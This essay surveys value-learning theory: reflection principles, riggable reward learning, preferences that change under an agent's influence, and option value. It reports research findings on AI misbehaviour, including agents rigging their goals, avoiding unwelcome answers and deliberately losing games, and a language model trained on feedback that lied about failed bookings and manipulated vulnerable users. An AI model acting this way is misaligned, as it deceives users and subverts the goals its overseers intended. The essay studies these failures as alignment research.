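A Bayesian robot's expected later belief equals its present belief, so an update that breaks this rule is faulty. Suppose the robot now gives "home" a probability of 60% and will become certain of whatever the user says, though the user is right only 55% of the time. The user has a 51% chance of saying "home", so the robot's expected later probability of home is 51% rather than 60%. With a truthful user and a mindworm, it would be 40%.

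Some faulty updates still pass this test. Suppose a defective memory chip will make the robot certain of home with probability 0.6 and certain of the office with probability 0.4, regardless of the facts. The average is 60%, which matches the robot's current estimate for home. But the robot would then be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it replaced the chip and went straight home.

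Skyrms uses a stricter condition. If the agent supposes that its later probability for a claim will be x, its present probability for the claim, on that supposition, should also be x. The memory chip fails this condition, because even supposing that it will be certain of home, the robot now thinks home is only 60% likely. When the condition is met, Good's theorem holds however the agent's beliefs change. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) had proved the theorem for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse that makes something more probable without making it certain. Skyrms extended the result to agents that get no new evidence and only think.

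That last case is close to what people do when they try to work out what they value. They often have no experiment to run and no one to ask, but they still expect to choose better after thinking it over.

### Looking inside an option

Good's theorem assumes that the agent already knows what its options are and how to score their outcomes. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, drop that assumption. They prove that when an agent has only a rough description of its options, stopping to think about them in more detail has positive expected value.

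They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a decision theory in which actions, circumstances and outcomes are all propositions. The same proposition can have both a probability and a utility, and it can always be divided into more specific ones. "Take the parcel home" includes "take it home and leave it on the doorstep" and "take it home and give it to a neighbour", even if the agent hasn't yet thought of either.

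Refining an action A means splitting it into two more specific versions, A₁ and A₂. Before refining A, the agent doesn't know the utilities u₁ and u₂ it will assign them, or the probability r it will assign to A₁ given that it does A. It does have a joint probability distribution over u₁, u₂ and r, which must meet two conditions.

The Refinement Reflection Principle requires the present valuation of A to equal the expected later one:

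U(A) = E[ r × u₁ + (1 − r) × u₂ ].

If an agent expects to value A more highly after thinking about it, it should already value A more highly. The other condition, refinement uncertainty, is that the agent sees some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

Now suppose that A is the agent's best option, and that r is always strictly between 0 and 1. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater if they differ. So

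E[ max(u₁, u₂) ] > E[ r × u₁ + (1 − r) × u₂ ] = U(A).

After refining A, the agent can choose the better version, so it expects to do better than it would by choosing A without thinking further.

Suppose the delivery robot has established that the parcel belongs at home and scores a home delivery at 0.8. Then it notices that it could leave the parcel on the doorstep or with the neighbour, and that without further thought it would be equally likely to do either. It expects to conclude that one option is worth 1 and the other 0.6, but it can't yet tell which. The average is 0.8, as the reflection principle requires. If it thinks first, it can choose the better option and get 1 instead of an expected 0.8, so thinking is worth 0.2.

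Because thinking takes time, London and Mohseni also work out when the agent should stop. If each round of refinement brings a smaller gain than the one before, and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the penalty for another round. For example, if the gains are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, and each round carries a penalty of 0.08, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.14.

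Refinement may also help when values have no common scale, which was Berlin's worry about a single true utility function. Suppose someone can tell either a hurtful truth or a kind lie, and can't weigh honesty against compassion. On reflection, they may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than the lie, so they no longer need to weigh the two. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability if the agent's uncertainty leaves room for such an option. They don't claim that it always happens, and a person who has no such option still has to choose between honesty and compassion.

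London and Mohseni extend the idea to conflicts between people. An arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and at first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. After thinking or talking, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. London and Mohseni show that in a symmetric bargaining problem, both sides expect to gain from refining their values in this way, provided they might turn out to weigh the parts differently.

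### Parts that the agent can't choose

The theorem guarantees a strict gain because it assumes that the agent can choose between the refined versions. Good's theorem guarantees only that the agent won't expect to lose.

Suppose the robot instead splits the home delivery into "the user is in when it arrives" and "the user is out". Again, one is worth 1 and the other 0.6, and they are equally likely. The robot can't choose which of these happens, so a home delivery is still worth 0.8 and distinguishing them gains it nothing. If it mistakes the two for options, it will score the home delivery at 1 and might turn down a better plan, such as an evening delivery worth 0.9.

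London and Mohseni allow for this in a footnote, noting that there may be a limit to how precisely an agent can control its actions, even if its thoughts have no such limit. Their theorem therefore applies to distinctions within the agent's control. But much of what a value learner needs to find out doesn't concern such distinctions. The user's answer may show that a whole option is better or worse than the robot thought, without giving the robot a new way to carry it out.

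Suppose the robot will learn that a home delivery is worth either 1 or 0.6, with equal probability, and it cannot influence which. If its next best option is worth 0.7, it will switch if it learns that the delivery is worth 0.6. Before learning, it therefore expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which is 0.05 more than the 0.8 it would expect without learning. If the next best option is worth 0.5, it will never switch and gains nothing, because, as in Good's theorem, learning has value only when it could change the robot's choice.

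The Refinement Reflection Principle has the same weakness as the averaging test for beliefs. Suppose that instead of the robot thinking about the doorstep and the neighbour, a random fault will make it score one of them at 1 and the other at 0.6. Its expected valuation of a home delivery is still 0.8, and the two versions are sure to differ, so both conditions hold. After the fault, the robot will choose the version it scores at 1. By the user's standards, this choice is random, and the delivery is still worth 0.8 on average. The apparent gain of 0.2 comes from scoring the choice with the faulty values that produced it.

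London and Mohseni describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already has, and they distinguish it from experiences that change what someone prefers. They don't intend their theorem to cover faults, but this restriction is part of their interpretation, and the formal conditions don't enforce it. A value learner needs something closer to Skyrms's stricter condition. Given that it will later score the doorstep at 1, it should already expect the doorstep to be worth 1. This rules out random faults, but a sincere answer from a well-informed user can meet the condition.

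### Should present values defer to later ones?

Under van Fraassen's reflection principle, people should defer to their later beliefs. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) explains that he first supported it with an argument about bets made at different times. Suppose the robot now thinks there is a 60% chance that the item belongs at home, but is certain that by tonight it will think the chance is 40%. A bookmaker can sell it a ticket for 0.6 that pays 1 if the item belongs at home, then buy the ticket back tonight for 0.4. The robot considers each price fair when it trades, but it is sure to lose 0.2.

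The obvious objection is that people can foresee becoming less reliable. Critics mostly used cases like that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. He would have been foolish to adopt beforehand the beliefs he expected to have while listening. Van Fraassen (1995) replied with a more general treatment that didn't rely on the betting argument.

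The difficulty is greater for values, because later preferences may be reasonable and still be a bad guide. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, considers a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse placed to judge by then, they should have that preference now.

Harman argues that the principle is false. One of her cases is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. If the girl does, she will love the child and be glad she had it, and she won't be confused or misinformed. Harman still thinks the girl should wait. The girl's later preference is reasonable because of a love that doesn't exist yet, so it gives her no reason to have the child now. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad to have had a different child.

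Harman suggests that beliefs differ from preferences because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, while preferences have no such common target. Someone with more evidence and equally good judgement, including one's later self, is therefore better placed to say what is true. The thought "I'll be glad I did it" is still often useful for choosing between preferences. For example, Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she expects to be glad tomorrow, and in that case her later gladness is a sign that working is the better choice.

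The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Later approval of such an experience is weak evidence in its favour, because the experience may have produced the approval. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) examines how to choose when one's values will change. His own example, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting.

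Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of selves with different values, and combining those values as a committee might. In an invented example, someone might now score staying child-free at 6 and being a parent at 4, but would score parenthood at 9 after becoming a parent. If the later self has a weight of w, becoming a parent scores 4 × (1 − w) + 9 × w, which is more than 6 when w is above 0.4, so the choice depends on how the selves are weighted.

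This approach would be risky for an artificial agent that could choose its own later values. If it could become a self that scored its situation at 100, giving that self a weight of even 3% would raise the total to almost 7, more than the 6 for staying as it is. The agent would then have the same reason to make itself easy to please as the chess program that could replace its goal with a constant score of 1. Pettigrew notes a related problem in work on nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice. Paul and Sunstein had objected to judging a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, because a nudge into a transformative experience might itself cause them to approve.

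A direct learning agent avoids much of this problem. Its estimate is a belief about a fixed true objective, so its updates have the common target that Harman finds missing from preferences. It can judge any expected update by whether the update would make its estimate more accurate. It should welcome a reliable user's correction and avoid a random fault, even if both would change its behaviour by the same amount.

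The agent can ask whether further learning about values is worth having only if there is a fixed true objective. If its user is deciding whether to adopt a child, the user's present and later values may both be sincere and well informed, yet incompatible. The agent can't work out which values to serve by gathering more evidence about each set, and the choice is harder still if its own advice helps determine which values the user ends up with.

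## What if the agent's own actions affect what it will learn?

A value learner decides whom to ask about its goal, when to ask and how to word the question. If those decisions affect the answer, the agent can partly choose its own goal while appearing to learn it. Armstrong called this "motivated value selection" in 2015 and looked for conditions that would prevent it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proved what such conditions do and don't guarantee.

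The agent has a single life of n steps, in which it learns its reward function and acts on it. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, and h again stands for a complete history. An environment determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a probability for each possible one. A reward function R gives each complete history a score.

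In this framework, a learning process is any rule that turns a complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h). The rule might be "believe what the user says" or "read the setting of this lever". An agent that follows policy π expects to score

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the outer sum covers complete histories and the inner sum covers reward functions. The agent judges everything it does by the reward function it will have learnt by the end. Dewey's value learner does the same, so neither agent clings to its present estimate. The trouble lies in P(R | h), because nothing in the formula requires this rule to track anything outside the agent's control.

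### Asking a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child undecided between banking and medicine. The child can ask one parent, always gets a definite answer, and adopts the career that parent names. Banking is easier, so in this simple version every history scores 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function. The child's learning rule never changes, but whether the child can exploit it depends on what the parents would say.

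| What the parents would say | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the odds |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career |

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one. Formally, there must be a distribution P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment μ, such that

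P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum covers all possible environments. The agent's belief about its goal is then just a translation of its belief about the world it is in. Its actions can affect how much it finds out, but not which world it was in from the start. The delivery robot is in this position if the item belongs at one address all along and the user's answer only reveals which.

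A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy doesn't affect the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. Otherwise, it is **riggable**. Reward functions can be averaged because they are lists of numbers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A Bayesian agent's expected later belief about the environment equals its present belief, whatever policy it follows. If the agent derives its belief about the goal from that belief, using fixed probabilities for each goal in each environment, its policy can't shift the expected goal either.

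The example of the independent parents shows that the reverse can fail. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of each career is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But there could be a family in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain that banking is the right career. That answer is consistent with this family, so banking must be the right career in it. If the child asks the father instead and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes medicine the right career in this family. The two careers can't both be right, so no fact about the family determines the career.

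### Reversing the answer without changing the odds

This may seem harmless when both parents are equally good sources, but the paper gives a more worrying example. A coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays White and its reward function gives 1 if White wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays Black and its reward function gives 0 if White wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

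Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing a competitive game is much easier than winning it, so the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose. The coin was supposed to determine which side the agent would fight for, but the agent has arranged to work against that side.

Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would rule this out, because it requires the expected goal to stay the same given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that the agent should want White to win from 1 to 0, even though the average over heads and tails stays the same.

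Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless prove a partial converse in Theorem 4. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a larger set of environments, but that set produces the same observations with the same probabilities. The agent's value for a policy depends only on those averages, so both processes lead to the same behaviour.

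The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For the independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable counterpart by giving each family one of these reward functions, where B is the banker function and D the doctor function:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 B − 0.5 D |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 B + 0.5 D |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 B + 0.5 D |
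| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 D − 0.5 B |

If the mother says "banker", the families in the top two rows are equally likely, and their reward functions average to B. The same holds for the other answers. But nobody in the story wanted a child to lose points for succeeding at medicine; the negative weights are there only to make the averages match.

For the chess agent, the construction treats how the coin would land with a swap and without one as two independent facts. Everyone else thinks of it as one coin, but the agent can never observe both outcomes, so its observations can't rule out that they are independent. An unriggable agent therefore behaves as though it were learning a fixed goal, but that goal may be one nobody intended.

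### Worse by every standard

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". If there is now a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, asking her leads to the banker function and a score of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 1, so the child asks the mother. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function.

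Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. Every policy leads to the same average reward function under such a process. If one policy is sure to do better than another by every candidate function, it also does better on average, so any agent that maximises V, even the chess agent, will prefer it.

They prove in Theorem 7 that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves averages, without changing the rule that determines which one the agent learns.

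The proof has a simple idea behind it. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead to different average reward functions, R₁ and R₂. Relabel them so that they give these scores:

| | Score after a | Score after b |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, which the agent learns after a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, which the agent learns after b | −1 | 0 |

The agent chooses a because it would get 1 from a and 0 from b, even though b scores one point higher than a under both functions. Relabelling can't cause this with an unriggable process, because the process remains unriggable after relabelling.

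The theorem allows that a riggable agent might never hurt itself with the reward functions it actually has. But that would be luck, because the learning process doesn't prevent such harm, and changing what the candidate goals reward could cause it.

### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small gridworld. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for taking the money, the doctor function gives 1 for taking the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The run ends when the agent takes either object or walks into a wall.

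The first parent the agent reaches determines its reward function. If it asks neither, it scores the outcome with an equal mixture of the two possible reward functions. The researchers trained this standard agent by Q-learning and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. They compared it with an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and they also used the mother's answer to calculate the true reward. The table gives the values of the best policies.

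| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true reward | True reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
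| The same thing, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer perfectly, but under its rule the answer counts only after the agent has heard it. The agent therefore takes four extra turns to make a pointless visit. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

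When both parents would say "doctor", the agent has the opposite incentive, which is to avoid asking. If it asks, it will get the doctor function and can score at most 1. If it doesn't, it can take the money and give itself half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move. It prefers not to hear an answer it already knows, like the agent in Armstrong's 2015 example of cakes and deaths.

With independent parents, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. The parents agree half the time, and the agent then earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

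That figure depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. The agent's own rule gave both parents equal standing, and if the researchers had sided with the father, the same behaviour would have earned the full 5.2. The result is better evidence for the narrower claim that an agent will follow whichever source is more convenient when two sources can disagree and the designer hasn't said which one counts. The refusal to ask is a more serious failure, because both parents would have said "doctor", so the agent's behaviour was wrong whichever parent is treated as the authority.

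### When Dewey's remark holds

The riggable child obeys the laws of probability, yet it seems to contradict Dewey's remark that an agent with well-behaved probabilities can't deliberately make one of its candidate goals more likely.

The probability of banking is 1 both before and after the conversation if the child plans to ask the mother, and 0 both before and after if the child plans to ask the father. Under either plan, the expected later probability equals the present one, as Bayes' rule requires. But Bayes' rule applies to beliefs at different times under a single plan, so it doesn't prevent the child from rigging the result by choosing which parent to ask.

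Whether Dewey is right therefore depends on how the designer builds the joint distribution over goals and histories. One way is to start with the environment and the goal:

P(μ) × P(R | μ) × P(h | μ, π).

Here the policy π affects only the history. Summed over all histories, the probability of each goal is the same whatever the agent does, so the remark is true. The delivery robot's 60% probability for "home" is an example, because taking a different route doesn't change where the item belongs.

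The other way is to start with the history and read the goal off it:

P(h | π) × P(R | h).

This is also a proper probability distribution. But summing over histories now gives each goal a probability that can depend on π, so the remark can fail. Suppose the delivery robot's rule is "the right address is the one the user names", and the user names the office if asked before noon and home if asked later. If the office is nearer, the robot will make sure to ask before noon.

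Dewey's formula works with either construction because it requires only the probability of each goal given a history. The remark holds only if "well-behaved" means both that the probabilities are coherent and that the agent's actions can't cause the goal.

The post *value learners and wireheading* informally tests a design by asking whether the agent would benefit from a magic button that rewrites human brains. Its example is an agent that flags images of the digit 9 and whose utility function changes when people correct it. If pressing the button would have positive expected utility, the design is faulty, even if the agent will only ever sort digits. An agent that scores itself by whatever people later say would press the button. It would gain nothing by doing so if it instead treated their words as evidence about the image and understood that words produced by the button carry no information.

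### What the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable, even one with no obvious hidden fact behind it. They illustrate it with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote there an hour ago can't alter its goal. If the agent must instead maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. If it must maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

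To apply the method, the designer fixes a default policy, π₀, and defines the goal in each environment as the one the agent would have learnt by following it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent's real policy doesn't appear in the formula. In the gridworld, the default policy was to walk east until reaching the mother, so the comparison agent took her answer as its goal. If it already knew what she would say, it could act on that answer without visiting her.

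Everitt and colleagues analyse the same idea for an agent whose user updates its reward function as it works. They call the default a safe policy because it should influence the user as little as possible. In their gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learnt how the user makes corrections can predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it collects them.

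According to their Claim 5, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have concerning its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the one it would have had under the safe policy. The claim needs the same three assumptions as their result for TI-considering agents. Under those assumptions, an actual update can affect the agent's score only by changing what the agent knows, and therefore what it does.

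With this method, the designer also doesn't have to supply the likelihood function that direct learning needs. A counterfactual agent can learn by observation how the user responds, as long as the user would respond in the same way under the safe policy.

But the agent may ignore a real correction. Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy is to wait beside the user, but it sets off and drops the item in a puddle, and the user tells it to go to a repair shop. If the robot had waited, the item would have stayed dry and the user would not have mentioned a repair shop, so the robot has no reason to obey unless its goal already covers wet items. This is a serious drawback because people often correct a machine for something it has just done.

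The designer also has to choose the safe policy, and that choice can determine the goal. If the safe policy in the gridworld had been to walk west, the father would have become the authority. Working out what would have happened under a policy the agent isn't following can also take a lot of computation.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If the process starts to cause trouble, the user can replace it with one that keeps the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

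Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action so that the expected result stays constant. This makes a process unriggable, but it can produce strange goals. Suppose one action always leads to reward function R, while another leads to R or R′ depending on a fair coin flip. If the designer takes the first action as the default, the repaired process gives either 1.5 R − 0.5 R′ or 0.5 R + 0.5 R′ after the second. The average is R, but half the time the agent has a reason to work against R′.

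None of these repairs limits how the agent gets its information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) covers games in which human and assistant share a reward function but the assistant can affect what the human sees. If the human always makes the choice with the best immediate reward, the assistant may do best by hiding something from her, because her choice will then reveal more about her preferences. For example, an assistant might hide the prices on a menu to find out which dish its user likes most. This incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or can communicate her preferences directly. But the assistant may have another reason to hide information if the human makes more mistakes when she has all of it.

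### When the user really changes

So far, the agent could change what the user said, but the preferences it was trying to learn stayed fixed. People's preferences also change, and an agent that spends enough time with someone may help change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the person a reward function θₜ at each time t. The agent's action helps determine both the next state of the world and the next reward function, θₜ₊₁.

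In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob wants the system never to show him any, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he does become one, he will want it always to show them to him, even if he loses interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, a situation the researchers call normatively ambiguous. The designer has to decide which preferences to use to judge the system's conduct.

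| Preferences used for scoring | What the system does to Bob | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | Favours making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Would keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is |
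| Those he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| All he could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often rules out doing anything |

If the agent scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the first counts as −100 and each later one as +100, so the total from converting him is positive from the third step. The policy that uses Bob's final preferences is even less cautious, because the converted Bob approves of his conversion in retrospect. Armstrong and colleagues' agent would behave this way if it learned by reading off Bob's preferences at the end. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles this policy, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

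They compared eight such objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or leave the system with little to do. Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. But planning far ahead can also lead to influence. They proved this for simple cases where an action permanently replaces one set of preferences with another. A system that scores each moment by the preferences of that moment will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences allow a higher average score in the long run.

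The counterfactual repair can be applied to a person who changes by using the preferences they would have had without the system. This protects Bob, but it fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he won't try unless someone motivates him, and he will hate it if he becomes one. Without the system he would keep his ambition, so the counterfactual goal favours poetry. The system therefore talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, even though the actual Derek then rates every further step at −10. The system could not influence its goal, but it changed Derek into someone who rejects that goal by pursuing it.

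### Feedback from people the agent can influence

A system can learn to steer people's feedback without an explicit model of their preferences. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else.

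The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour. Most of the tricks also exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, which is closer to the child choosing a parent than to the conversion of Bob. In one set of tasks, however, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks, so more users tried it. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

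Even an agent with no wish to manipulate anyone has to choose how to word its questions, and the wording can affect the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people partly construct their preferences while expressing them. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their preferences also vary depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want influences what they want.

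If a person's preferences depend on how the agent behaves, this undermines the definition of uninfluenceable learning. The definition needs a distribution P(R | μ) that links each environment to the goals that might be right in it, but here the environment supplies a different set of preferences for each policy the agent might follow. The designer can pick one set, such as the preferences the person has today or would have had without the agent, and the agent will then be unable to influence its target. But the agent can't discover whether that set was the right one to pick. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems welcome, so the mathematics may not determine the correct choice.

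The later paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* assumes that preferences change in a sequence fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect them. That may suit changes caused by age or the seasons, but it doesn't cover Bob or Derek. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from individuals to populations by studying how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

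Kanwal and Tran would give up the fixed target and instead regulate the agent's influence on people's values. They want those values to develop in ways that are coherent, grounded in evidence and free of manipulation, and that people endorse on reflection. Endorsement alone isn't enough, because the converted Bob may sincerely endorse what happened to him. Someone would have to define manipulation without relying on Bob's preferences from either before or after his conversion.

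## Does expecting to learn more make an agent careful about irreversible choices?

Some information arrives whether or not an agent asks for it. Suppose the delivery robot's user is on a plane and will send the right address after landing. The robot can't hurry the message or affect its contents, so it only has to decide whether to wait for the message or deliver before it comes.

Suppose also that the robot can't retrieve the item after handing it over. It still assigns 60% probability to home and 40% to the office, and a correct delivery is still worth 1, but each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.9. We ignore travel time. Delivering to home now is worth 0.6. If the message will arrive in t steps, waiting for it is worth 0.9^t, because the robot will then know the address.

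| Steps until the message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 |

The robot should therefore wait up to four steps, but not five. At even odds it should wait up to six, since 0.9⁶ is 0.531. If it were already 90% sure of one address, it would gain nothing by waiting even one step. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that has to estimate one of two rewards from noisy observations. Delay is often best when the two are hard to tell apart at first and waiting loses little reward.

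Economists use the term "option value" for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Only the direct learning robot waits to learn more. A TI-ignoring robot never waits, because it scores a home delivery at 0.6 now and 0.54 one step later. A TI-considering robot that weights the addresses by their probabilities foresees the message, but it doesn't wait either, because it scores the result of waiting at only 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.468.

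Uncertainty about the timing can make waiting more attractive. If the message has a 20% chance of arriving at each step, the average wait is five steps, yet waiting is worth

(0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.643,

which is more than 0.6. Early messages gain the robot more than late ones lose it.

The case for waiting also depends on the delivery being final. Suppose the message will arrive in one step and the robot could move a misdelivered item to the right address one step after that. Delivering to the house now would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.924, compared with 0.9 for waiting, so the robot should deliver immediately and correct any mistake later.

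### Gains and losses from delay

*Option Value and Flexibility* traces the general idea to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. They showed that if the benefits of earlier and later decisions simply add up, the prospect of learning always favours more flexible decisions, a result known as the irreversibility effect. Epstein stressed in 1980 how much this assumption restricts the result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails for decision-makers who are very reluctant to accept less now in return for more later.

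*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) splits the comparison into two quantities. The information gain is how much better the agent does by choosing after the news rather than before it, with the action delayed in both cases. The delay loss is what the agent gives up by carrying out the same choice later. For the robot, after a delay of t steps, these are 0.4 × 0.9^t and 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^t). The gain exceeds the loss at four steps (0.262 against 0.206) but not at five (0.236 against 0.246).

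Liu and colleagues study problems in which some actions expire while the agent waits. They prove that if the gain is at least as large as the loss, the agent need only consider the actions about to expire and can leave the rest for later. One of the expiring actions is to end the current stage and wait for the news. Waiting doesn't always preserve a choice. For example, if the office closes before the user lands, waiting leaves the house as the only place to deliver, so a robot that would otherwise wait should deliver there now.

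### An assistance game with a late answer

The robot in these examples earns nothing while it waits. More often, an agent has useful work to do in the meantime, and some of that work may damage things its user turns out to care about. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as an assistance game in which the human reveals the entire true objective at a random time. Before then, the assistant sees the state of the world but learns nothing about the objective. The human's actions only communicate, and the assistant can't affect when the human reveals the objective.

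The assistant's expected reward splits at the moment of revelation:

E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ V̄(sₜ) ].

Here R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. V̄(s) is the average, over the same candidates, of the most reward the assistant could collect from state s onwards if it knew which candidate was right.

Before time t, the assistant's behaviour can't depend on the true objective, so only each state's average reward across the possible objectives matters. From time t, the assistant can follow the best policy for whichever objective the human has revealed, starting from the state its earlier actions led to. As in Good's theorem, the assistant benefits from learning the objective because it can then choose differently for each one.

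Turner and colleagues rewrite the second part using POWER, a rescaled version of V̄ that leaves out the reward for the current state. The best policy therefore balances average reward now against the ability to achieve a range of goals later. In practice, the designer's imperfect reward function, or proxy, stands in for R̄. Turner and colleagues compare the assistant to a driver between passengers who parks near many potential customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

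The timing of the answer sets the balance. If it will never come, the assistant can't do better than to maximise R̄. If it comes immediately, there is nothing to trade off. If it has a fixed probability p of coming at each step, the assistant can act as an ordinary planner with the reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p V̄(s)

and a discount of (1 − p)γ. This is much easier to compute than the solution to a general problem with hidden information. It also suits a designer who knows only the average time to the answer, because a fixed probability per step assumes the least beyond that average.

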